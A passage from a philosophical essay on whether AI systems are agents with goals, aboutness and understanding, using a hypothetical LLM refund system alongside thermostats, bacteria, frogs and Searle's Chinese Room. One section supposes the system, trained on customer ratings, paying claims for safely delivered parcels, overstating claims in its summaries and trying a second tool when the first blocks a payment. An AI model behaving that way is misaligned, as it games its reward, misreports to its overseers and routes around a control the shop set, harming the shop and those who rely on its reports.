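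and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so treacherous that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, with p = 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. A clockwork mouse built to go right would have looked just as clever on the original ice, but it would keep going right.

The change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it and adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changing a mechanism, such as the slipperiness of the ice, from interfering with a single event, such as pushing the mouse once. Their algorithms record how the parts of a system respond to changes in mechanisms, and use this to identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

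Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat by imagining that its heater starts to cool the room. The existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same usually holds for a program trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the finished program does not. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a problem for the definition, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

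An individual bacterium probably fails this test too. If we move the sugar, it swims to the new place without needing a new policy. To test it, we would have to make its usual manoeuvres take it away from the sugar, then see whether it learned the opposite ones. Most likely only its descendants would acquire them, through natural selection. A chess program that works out its moves from a list of rules will play differently as soon as someone changes how the knight moves in that list, but a program that has only learned which moves tend to win will not.

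To test whether the refund system adapts, suppose the payment service starts charging customers whenever it receives a refund request. If the confirmation still reads "refund complete", the system won't adapt, but neither would a clerk who saw the same message. If it reads "customer charged 40 pounds", the model's next output may be an attempt to reverse the charge. Strictly speaking, the model's policy has not changed, because the same fixed numbers are processing a different text. But the loop as a whole behaves differently because its output had a different effect. This change lasts only as long as the conversation. Unless the software saves a note somewhere, the next customer will be charged as well, whereas a clerk would have warned colleagues.

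The table gives the results for all four cases. The verdict on the bacterium in the second column is from Barandiaran and colleagues, and the verdict on the thermostat in the third is from Kenton and colleagues. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Sustains itself by its own norms | Would change its policy if its outputs had other effects |
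|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, unless it can learn | No | No, but yes together with its designers |
| Bacterium | Yes, if a change in sensitivity is a change of rule | Yes | Probably not, but yes together with its evolution |
| Chess program | Yes, if it computes between moves and learns from its games | No | Yes, if it plans from rules that someone can change |
| Refund system | Depends on what we record | No | To some extent, within one conversation |

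The definitions differ in more than strictness. A bacterium passes the biological test and probably fails the causal one, while a planning chess program does the reverse. Someone who calls the refund system an agent "in a minimal sense" therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

### A profile instead of a verdict

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung responds to this kind of disagreement by scoring each system on five dimensions instead of classifying it as an agent or not. The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. For its minimal form, Dung borrows Dennett's test of whether ascribing a goal helps us predict or understand the system's behaviour. A pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't persistently seek or maintain any state. A chess program has a goal, and by this standard a thermostat seems to have one too.

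A more demanding form of agency requires a system to represent separately how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it. Psychologists can test animals for this by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant to it. A rat that was pressing to get the food presses less, while a rat that presses from habit carries on.

The second dimension, autonomy, concerns whether a system starts its own activity and how far it relies on learning instead of built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help, and planning is the ability to make decisions that build on one another over time. Dung calls the fifth dimension intentionality, meaning the ability to act for reasons, not the property of being about something. He thinks a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or reject them.

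The refund system would score unevenly. The whole loop scores much higher on efficacy than the model alone because it moves money without an employee's help. It scores low on autonomy because it waits for a complaint. It shows a little planning when it checks the courier's record before paying, at least if it learned that order rather than being programmed to follow it. Its score for acting for reasons is disputed.

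Dung says that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, it may be that neither the bacterium nor the refund system has more agency than the other, since the bacterium starts moving by itself and the refund system may plan better. A yes-or-no verdict would hide this. It would also hide that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, is an agent with very low efficacy but high scores on everything else. Dung can still say that something without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, because he thinks the other four dimensions presuppose goal-directedness.

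The profile is useful for comparing designs. For example, giving a chatbot access to payments raises its efficacy and may leave its other scores unchanged. But Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible, reasoning that a theory that excluded them couldn't describe the differences between machines. That assumption is reasonable for a comparison tool, but it can't persuade anyone who accepts the four-premise argument, because they can accept the scores on the first four dimensions and say that the dispute is only about the fifth.

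### The octopus and its arm

About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours, and when the animal fetches food, nerves in the arm determine where the arm bends. Figà-Talamanca argues that such an arm meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions because it responds to touch and chemicals, moves with some independence from the brain, and adjusts its movements to what it is handling. But we say that the octopus, not the arm, fetched the food, because the arm's movements make sense only as part of what the whole animal is doing.

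He thinks the same is true of AI systems. What they do makes sense only in relation to the people who use them or the larger social and technical arrangement they belong to, so he locates the agency there. He proposes calling them "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the environment that an agent uses and modifies for some purpose. AI systems are responsive because they can change their behaviour somewhat independently of the user, and contested because it can be hard to tell whose action they helped carry out. This description fits the refund quite well.

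A defender of Floridi and Sanders might reply that the arm isn't adaptable, since Figà-Talamanca accepts that the octopus stores what it learns about objects in its central brain. The defender might instead accept that the arm is a small agent. Some researchers already treat it as a separate cognitive system, though this is controversial. But if the curling of a severed arm is an action, the word "action" no longer distinguishes what something does from what happens inside it.

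A more serious difficulty for the argument is that the clerk's work also makes sense only in relation to the shop. Someone who had never heard of shops, refunds or couriers couldn't explain why she types 40 into a box, yet she is still acting when she types it. So a part can be an agent even if its behaviour makes sense only within a larger whole. The clerk seems to differ from the arm in that she also has purposes of her own.

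### Who supplies the intelligence

One of Van Lier's two objections to Floridi, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, is that his concept of an agent is too broad. In their 2004 paper, Floridi and Sanders first define an agent as any system that initiates a change in its environment, and they remark that on this definition a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then means little more than "cause". This is a fair criticism of their starting point, but she doesn't discuss the three conditions they then add, which exclude earthquakes because an earthquake can't change the rules that govern its behaviour.

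Her other objection is that language models have not separated action from intelligence, because a person supplies the intelligence by writing a suitable prompt, judging the result and correcting it. The model and its user produce a meaningful text together, so the agent is the pair. She borrows this idea of collaborative agency from Sven Nyholm, who applies it to automated cars and weapons and says the human partner supervises the machine and has authority over it. If she is right, Floridi has shown only that one part of the agent lacks intelligence.

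This describes a person drafting a letter with ChatGPT in 2023 better than it describes the refund. The customer started the process but didn't supervise it or have any authority over it, and no employee saw the case. The manager and the engineers contributed intelligence in advance, through the shop's instructions and the choice of tools. But a clerk also works from instructions that someone else devised, and nobody concludes that only her manager acts. Van Lier could answer that the clerk has to understand the instructions to apply them to a new case. Van Lier would then be relying on a claim about what the software lacks, and no longer on where humans contribute their intelligence.

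Van Lier doesn't rule out that machines will be agents. She suggests keeping the word "agent" for things that something can be "up to", an idea she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. An animal must eat, but when it eats and how it reaches its food are up to the animal. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's notion of "indeterminate determinability", meaning that an agent follows stable patterns shaped by its nature, history and surroundings but can always depart from them.

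A language model has something like both halves of this, since training gives it stable patterns and the software usually picks each token partly at random. But random choice isn't what Steward and van Lier mean. If the system refunds 99 customers and refuses the hundredth because of an unlikely token, the refusal was no more up to the system than a coin toss is up to the coin. Van Lier also asks whether an agent must be able not to respond at all, and leaves open whether language models can do that.

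### Whose goals they are

Barandiaran's condition on norms, the comparison with the octopus's arm and the intuition about the clerk all lead to the same objection, that any goals the machine seems to have belong to someone else. Figà-Talamanca, citing Popa, argues that present AI systems fail the biological conditions because programmers design the systems' goals. Others would say the goals belong to the users. On either view, the refund system is a tool and doesn't itself want to settle complaints.

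This is plausible for a program whose steps someone wrote out in advance, but harder to maintain for goals that a system acquires in training. Suppose the shop's developers train the model on ratings from customers, who rate it higher when they get money. The system might then start to pay claims for parcels that arrived safely, make claims look stronger in its summaries than they are, and try a second tool when the first one blocks a payment. Neither the manager nor the engineers want this. A customer may be pleased with her own refund, but she has no wish to see everyone else refunded. So if the system has a goal, it isn't simply a copy of anyone else's.

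When something gets in this system's way, it reaches the same result by a different route. Dung requires this pattern for minimal goal-directedness. A sceptic could reply that the system has no goal and is only faulty, like a hammer with a loose head, but a loose hammer doesn't work around obstacles. For a high degree of autonomy, Dung requires that a system be able to develop goals its designer did not intend. The causal test supports a more cautious conclusion. If paying no longer led to high ratings, the finished model would go on paying until further training changed it. Kenton and colleagues would then have reason to locate the goal in the model together with its training, not in the model alone.

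If the objection rests on where a goal came from, it also rules out many human goals. Evolution gave people hunger and the wish to protect their children, but nobody says that these goals are evolution's and not theirs. The clerk had no interest in lost parcels until the shop hired her to settle complaints, yet settling this one is now her goal. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people can internalise social norms, act on them, and succeed or fail by them. Dung thinks a good account of agency should not depend on whether evolution or a designer produced the system.

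If the clerk's goals are hers and the system's are not, the reason must be how each of them has the goal now. The clerk can reconsider hers. She can decide that the refund policy is unfair, argue with her manager or resign. That ability is one candidate for the difference, but requiring it for every goal would be too strict, because a bacterium can't reconsider anything, and neither can a baby that wants milk.

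Another candidate is that failure matters to the clerk. Barandiaran and colleagues require that success or failure affect the individual. A clerk who handles complaints badly may be embarrassed or lose her job, and a bacterium that keeps missing the sugar dies. A month of wrong refunds doesn't harm the system. Its developers may retrain it or switch it off, but nothing in it works to prevent that, at least in the design described here. This is a better reason to deny that the goal is the system's own. It would exclude nearly all present software, and it doesn't depend on who first set the goal.

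But a goal may not require this kind of vulnerability. We can imagine someone whom nothing could harm or upset, who still sets out to teach a child to read and changes her method when the first one fails. It would be odd to deny that teaching the child is her goal. A defender of the biological view could answer that she cares whether the child learns, while the refund system doesn't care about anything. But bacteria presumably don't care about anything either, so a defender who gives this answer has to give up the idea that staying alive is enough to have a goal.

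Premise 2 of the four-premise argument requires the system to have states of its own that are about something, and a goal in the minimal sense need not involve any. A bacterium can pursue sugar although, on Barandiaran's account, it has no thought of sugar or of survival. If the refund system is like the bacterium, it could pursue the goal of settling complaints, and even do so for itself, without any internal state that is about a complaint.

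## Intentionality: what makes a state or a symbol about something

When a clerk refunds a customer because she believes the parcel is lost, her belief is a state that is about the parcel. A bacterium can swim towards sugar without having any state that is about sugar. According to premise 2 of the four-premise argument, doing anything intentionally requires states like the clerk's, and according to premise 3, having such states requires understanding. Both premises are hard to assess without some account of what makes a state or a symbol about anything.

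### Brentano's thesis

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval idea of intentionality to separate mind from matter. He held that aboutness is the mark of the mental, meaning that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, is directed at an object. Someone who judges, for example, must judge something to be so, and someone who hopes must hope for something.

Aboutness is unusual for a physical relation. A courier can only drop a parcel that exists, but a clerk can worry about a parcel that a dishonest customer made up. If a lost parcel is the manager's birthday present, whoever dropped the parcel also dropped the present, but the clerk may believe that the parcel is lost without believing that the present is lost.

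Being mental and being about something don't always seem to go together. Gloom is a mental state but needn't be about anything in particular, and the courier's tracking record is about a parcel although it is only a row in a database. Searle calls the record's aboutness derived, while that of the clerk's belief is original. He also warns against mistaking figures of speech for either kind. When we say that a lawn is thirsty, nothing in the lawn is about water, even in the derived sense.

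There is a quick argument that some aboutness must be original. The record gets its aboutness from people's thoughts. If those thoughts got theirs from something else, that source would need a source too, and if everything got its aboutness from something else, there would be no aboutness to pass on.

Even if Brentano was right, premise 3 doesn't follow. His thesis implies that anything with aboutness of its own has mental states, but a mental state may require much less than understanding. A baby can hear her mother's voice, however little she understands. To derive premise 3 from his thesis, a defender needs a further claim, such as Searle's later view that aboutness depends on consciousness.

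### The intentional stance

Dennett rejected original intentionality, partly because of how we predict what systems do. We can predict a system's behavior from its physics or design, or we can adopt what he calls the intentional stance and treat the system as rational. We then work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

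Suppose a customer tells the refund system that her parcel arrived but the box was empty. Nobody at the shop wrote a rule for this, and the courier's record says "delivered". An engineer might reason that the system ought to believe the customer has no goods and ought to want to settle justified complaints, and so predict that it will either pay or ask for a photograph. If such predictions keep coming true for many kinds of complaint, then on Dennett's view the system really has those beliefs and desires, because anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

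This seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. Dennett answers with a story about Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle and so don't need to credit humans with beliefs. A Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction through an enormous calculation and can't see how the human managed it with so little. According to Dennett, the Martian has missed a real pattern in what people do.

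Philosophers disagree about what the success of the intentional stance shows about whether a system really has beliefs. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the true nature of the system. This is a weaker claim than Dennett's. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a stronger claim than either. He treats the success of the stance as evidence that a system has beliefs, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On List's view, we could find that the stance works well for the refund system and later learn, by examining how the system works, that it has no beliefs. Dennett's view leaves much less room for such a discovery.

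A thermostat is a problem for all of these accounts, since we can predict its behaviour by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition. Roughly, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they bring together cases that no single mechanism explains. A bending strip of metal explains everything the thermostat does, so talk of wanting adds nothing. A refund program that pays whenever it finds the letter L in a status field also fails the condition, because that one check explains every refund.

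The condition's implications for a language model are less clear, because they depend on how detailed the mechanical explanation has to be. The same computation produces every token, so in one sense a single mechanism explains all the model's outputs. But the firing of neurons is also a single mechanism in that sense, and it doesn't explain why the clerk pays for both an empty box and a missing parcel.

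### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's other reply is that human thoughts no more have original aboutness than the states of a vending machine do. He describes a drinks machine, built in the United States, with a device that detects quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the device into Q. We call this a mistake because the machine's makers meant Q to occur when a quarter was in the slot.

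Someone then moves the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coin it can't tell from a US quarter. On the first day, a customer inserts a quarter-balboa and the machine goes into state Q. This could be another mistake, or Q could now mean that there is a quarter-balboa in the slot. If the new owner chose the machine because it is good at detecting quarter-balboas, we will soon say that Q is about those, and that a visitor who inserts a US quarter has fooled it, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q is about depends on what people use the machine for, and during the move there may be no definite answer.

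Searle could agree with all of this, because he thinks that machines have only derived aboutness. Dennett then argues that the same is true of people. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule. To protect the capsule, she designs a robot that can find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots. She can't instruct it while she is asleep, so it has to work out for itself what to do. Every aim the robot forms comes from her wish to survive. If that makes the aboutness of its states merely derived, Dennett argues, then ours is derived too, because natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes.

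Dennett rejects a premise of the quick argument for original aboutness, that something must already have aboutness to give it to something else. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he credits Darwin with showing how a process can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Natural selection understands nothing and has no aboutness, yet on his account it produced creatures whose states are about things.

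This is a good reply to the quick argument, but it doesn't show that human aboutness is derived in the way a road sign's is. A sign is about a bend in the road because people read it that way. Natural selection may explain how the clerk came to have beliefs, but it doesn't interpret them, and explaining their origin doesn't show that her belief is about the parcel only because something else interprets it that way. If "derived" means borrowed from someone's interpretation or use, her belief can have an evolutionary history and its aboutness can still be original.

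This supports premise 3 less than it may seem to. If a history of blind selection can produce original aboutness in animals, then being made by an earlier process doesn't rule it out in software, provided that process does more than give the software an interpretation.

### The frog and the pellet

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how a history of selection could make a state about something. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics because it explains meaning by function or purpose.

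An account of what makes a state about something has to allow for error, because a belief or a report can be false. An account on which a state is about whatever regularly causes it doesn't allow for this. When a fly passes in front of a frog, certain cells respond and the frog shoots out its tongue. The same happens when an experimenter rolls a small dark pellet past it. On this account, the cells' response would be about flies or pellets, and the frog would be right both times. It could never be wrong, because anything that regularly set off the response would become part of what the response was about.

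Functions allow for misrepresentation. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, frogs have cells that respond to small moving things because this response helped their ancestors catch flies. The response's function is therefore to occur when a fly is within reach. When a pellet rolls past, the cells respond even though there is no fly, so the frog misrepresents the pellet as a fly. In general, a state means that something is the case if its function is to occur when that is the case.

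*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains Millikan's view that, to be about something, a state must perform its function by corresponding to how things are. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but that doesn't make it about blood. A honeybee's dance varies with where the nectar is, and other bees find the nectar because they respond to those variations.

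Dretske and Millikan explain the function differently. Dretske starts from the information a state carries, as smoke carries information about fire. The state comes to represent something when evolution or learning gives it control over behaviour because it carried that information. Millikan starts from whatever uses the state. The frog's tongue and stomach can feed it only if the thing in front of it is food, so for her the state represents that food is there. Someone who looks only at what the cells can detect may conclude that the state represents small dark moving things, in which case responding to the pellet is not a mistake.

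Jerry Fodor thought that appealing to evolution could not settle which of these answers is right, because nearly all the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were food. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact to find about the frog, just as there may be none about the vending machine on its first day in Panama.

Whichever answer is right, the frog has a state that is about something, and nobody thinks it understands what a fly is. If teleosemantics is correct, premise 3 is false on any demanding sense of "understands". A defender of premise 3 could say that the frog understands flies a little, because it responds to them in a fitting way. But then a data processor might also understand a little, and premise 4 would be doubtful.

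The defender does better to point out that premise 3 is about the states that premise 2 requires, those that produce intentional action. The frog's response to a fly leads more or less directly to snapping. The clerk's belief that the parcel is lost can lead her to pay, to telephone the courier or to do nothing, depending on what else she believes and wants. Perhaps only states that combine with others in this way can make a doing intentional, and perhaps they require understanding. This is plausible, but it no longer concerns aboutness as such. The defender would have to show that beliefs need understanding and that simpler representations don't.

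### Swampman

The best-known objection to teleosemantics uses a thought experiment of Davidson's. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing philosophy. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so none of its states has a function. Teleosemantics therefore seems to imply that Swampman has no thoughts about anything, although it talks and behaves just as Davidson would have.

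Davidson drew the same conclusion, though not from teleosemantics. He held that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and he did not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it made or have any thoughts. Many philosophers find this absurd. Anyone who combines teleosemantics with premises 1 and 2 must also deny that Swampman acts when it opens Davidson's front door.

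Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts and argues that this doesn't count against her theory, which is about what beliefs are, not what the word "belief" means. Similarly, a chemist can maintain that water is H2O even though we can imagine lakes filled with some other liquid. Swampman has something in its chest just like a heart, but on her view it lacks a heart's function because its presence isn't explained by earlier hearts having pumped blood. Defenders can add that Swampman would acquire functions as it learned, and so would soon have thoughts in the ordinary way.

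Software makes the oddity harder to dismiss, though it may be reasonable to distrust intuitions about an event this unlikely. If the shop copies its model to a second computer, the copy inherits the original's training history and whatever functions that training produced. If a random number generator happened to produce the same file, that file would have no such history. Running either file would produce the same refunds for the same customers, yet only the copy could contain states about parcels. Someone who finds this incredible should prefer a theory such as Dennett's intentional stance, which makes aboutness depend on what a system can do now.

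### An ant's track and a model's words

The refund system also sends sentences, which may be about something even if none of the system's states are. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so Putnam denied that the track depicts him. If ants happened to trace "I have refunded you" in the sand, the words wouldn't be about anyone's money either.

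Some sceptics think that a language model's words don't refer to anything. Developers train the model on text, which gives it the forms of words but not the things they stand for. The model has never seen or carried a parcel, so, they argue, its word "parcel" can't refer to parcels.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that people often refer to things they have never encountered. They describe a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano comes from one sentence, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His one substantive belief fits Gödel, so it can't make the name refer to Peano. The name refers to Peano because of its history, which runs from Luke through the text he read and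 earlier speakers back to Peano himself.

This is a version of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Saul Kripke defended it for names, and Putnam for words such as "elm" and "beech". Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because earlier speakers used it that way and because she defers to people who know about trees.

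A model's training text has such a history too. The word "parcel" is in it because people were writing about parcels. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model trained only on text may still produce words that refer, provided it belongs to the community whose use of the words goes back to the things. The history counts even if nobody can trace it, and Luke couldn't trace his.

It is harder to say what belonging to the community requires. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, quotes Kripke's requirement that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. Without this requirement, someone who named her dog after Castro would be talking about the Cuban leader whenever she called the dog. If reference needs such an intention, whether a system's words refer to anything depends on whether the system can have that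 intention, which is a question about its states.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can't be very demanding. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as others do. The intention can't be to talk about whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, or Luke would be referring to Gödel. It also can't require thinking about language, because small children refer to things without any idea of a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the implicit intention.

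They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact, and who learns to write "Get me out of here!" It would be strange to deny that his words refer. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, so the example shows only that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It doesn't show whether the words of a system that may have no wants or intentions also refer.

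*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, makes a case that doesn't depend on any such intention. A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand will mostly copy passages from its training text. The copies mean what the originals meant because a causal chain connects the two. The same can be true of a single word, such as "Shakespeare". This meaning is derivative, like that of a library book, which can be about Shakespeare without the library itself referring to him.

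Both arguments distinguish the refund message from the ants' track, but neither shows that the system itself refers to anything, which Mandelkern and Linzen treat as a separate question. History also can't settle what some of the message's words refer to. Through centuries of use, "I" has come to refer to whoever is using it. To know what it refers to in "I have refunded you", we need to know who is using it, which may be the system, the shop or nobody.

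### Words that do their job without a mind

Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model has no states that are about anything. He begins with a 2023 attempt by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière to show that models do have such states. On their account, a state needs a causal link to the thing it represents, which text can supply, and a function that involves the world. Training a model to predict missing words seems to give it only a function that involves other words. But developers also adjust models using people's judgements of whether an answer is true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière thought this might supply a function that involves the world.

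Grindrod finds it odd that such an adjustment should determine whether a model has aboutness, since models were already impressive without it. This objection isn't very convincing, because we can infer little about what function a change confers from how much it improves performance. A small mutation, for example, can give an organ a new function. Developers have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning since he wrote.

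His positive argument is about words. Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of a statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief. This function comes from the history of such sentences, not from a mental state behind each use, so a statement still has it when the hearer doesn't believe what is said, and would have it even if the speaker had nothing in mind.

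On this account, a use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why someone or something has produced it again. The ant's track fails this test because its shape has nothing to do with what English words are for. Grindrod thinks a language model passes. People used "refunded" where it did a certain job, and training made the model sensitive to where they used it, so that job is part of why the word appears in the message. He thinks a very simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before fails, because it is unlikely to capture why people used the word. Lederman and Mahowald would be more generous to the simple program, since they require only the right causal chain.

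Freire and colleagues object that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it is neutral on whether a model connects words with the world intentionally, so it can't justify crediting a model with mental properties. Grindrod could accept this, because he set out to explain meaningful words without appealing to such properties. But the objection limits how others can use his result, because Premise 2 requires states of the system's own, and a meaningful sentence on a customer's screen isn't one. The message might be about her refund in every sense that matters to her, even if the system that produced it has no state that is about anything.

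### Beliefs and desires in software

Beliefs and desires are the obvious candidates for the states in premise 2. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some agentic systems have both, according to most leading theories of belief and desire. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Software keeps a file for each character with its background, its goals and English descriptions of what it has observed. The software selects relevant memories, then uses a language model to draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the character's day. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other villagers, asked what they would like to do there and included their answers in its plans.

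Some philosophers identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to behave. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. The party planner fits this account well. It also fits Dennett's view, because without the goal of a party its many conversations would seem unrelated.

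Beyond behaviour, Fodor required inner states that can be true or false, cause what the system does, and roughly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, for example that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the character's file meet all three conditions. Fodor believed that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these systems the language is English.

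For premise 2, this is their weakest step. English sentences can be true or false, but so can the courier's tracking record, which gets its meaning from the people who use it. A sentence in a file can be true and cause what the system does without being the system's own belief, just as a note on the clerk's desk isn't her belief. Fodor's conditions establish what premise 2 needs only if the states' meaning doesn't depend on someone else's use or interpretation of them.

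Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdict is false or doubtful on several theories. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system with no conscious experiences would at most be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a system that can't feel pleasure wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone could act from duty alone and take no pleasure in it. That is a fair objection to the hedonic theory, at least if acting from duty involves a desire.

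Psychofunctionalists, who define belief by the role it plays in the best scientific account of human cognition, may also deny that such software has beliefs, because it is organised so differently from us. Counting the theories on each side does little to settle the question, since most of the philosophers who proposed them were thinking about people and animals.

List reaches a similar conclusion in an argument about free will. He thinks that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. For the first condition, he defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and he thinks we have good reason to credit many AI systems with both. He considers the objection that a language model may answer a reworded question differently, which suggests that it has no stable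 belief about the answer. In reply, he cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that having accurate beliefs might be a good way to predict text, so training could produce them. They say that whether it has done so is largely an empirical matter.

List's account of control suggests one way to test whether a system's internal state works as a belief does. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without the state, and would still have happened if the state had been present in other, similar circumstances. Suppose some internal state of the refund system might be the belief that the parcel is lost. If removing the state stops the payment, but even with the state present the system does not pay when an equally honest customer words her complaint less politely, the state meets only the first condition. If the state leads to payment however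 she words the complaint, and to a call to the courier when the shop's instructions require that instead, it works much as the clerk's belief does.

Such a state might also be about something without depending on a reader's interpretation. Suppose the shop trained the model on whether its refunds turned out to be correct, and training strengthened this state because it tended to occur when parcels were lost. On the teleosemantic account, the state would then be about lost parcels for the same sort of reason that the frog's response is about flies. The shop would have decided what counted as correct, but the state would function without anyone interpreting it or even knowing it was there. Whether the system understood anything about parcels would be a further question, as it is with the frog and flies.

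## Understanding: the Chinese Room argument and its replies

In the 1970s, some researchers said that computer programs could understand stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Suppose that in one story a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program answers that he didn't, even though that isn't stated in the story. It can do this because the programmers gave it a description of what usually happens in restaurants, which they called a script.

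Searle invented the Chinese Room to show that these programs understood nothing, and that no program could produce understanding merely by running. If he was right, premise 4 of the four-premise argument is true, and a system that only processes data does not understand.

### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He speaks English but no Chinese, and he might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese symbols, which they call a script, a story and questions, but he doesn't know this. They also give him rules in English, which they call the program. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the symbols he hands back "answers".

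Eventually the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and those answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He is doing everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the stories either. Schank's program is only an example, because a person could follow the rules of any program without knowing what the symbols mean.

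Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well and German even less. But he insists that his understanding of Chinese, like a computer's understanding of anything, is zero.

By 1984 he had turned this into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
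- Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The room supports the premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, since Searle has all the syntax he needs and still has no semantics for the Chinese. The premise that programs are purely formal is ambiguous, because a program on paper is purely formal and does nothing, whereas a running computer is a physical machine. David Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, that syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness and that cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake.

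The recipe parody is unfair in one respect, because a recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, while the same program can run on silicon chips or water pipes, or be carried out by a person with a pencil. Searle thinks these systems have too little in common to produce understanding. But they share more than symbols on paper, because in each of them physical states cause one another in the same pattern. Searle's argument works only if no such pattern is ever enough for understanding, and the fact that programs are formal doesn't establish that.

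### The man and the system

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. That system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. The reply is an objection to the premise about syntax because, if the reply is right, the fact that Searle understands no Chinese is not evidence about whether the system does. In the shop's case, any understanding of the complaint would, on this view, belong to the whole loop of model, transcript and tools.

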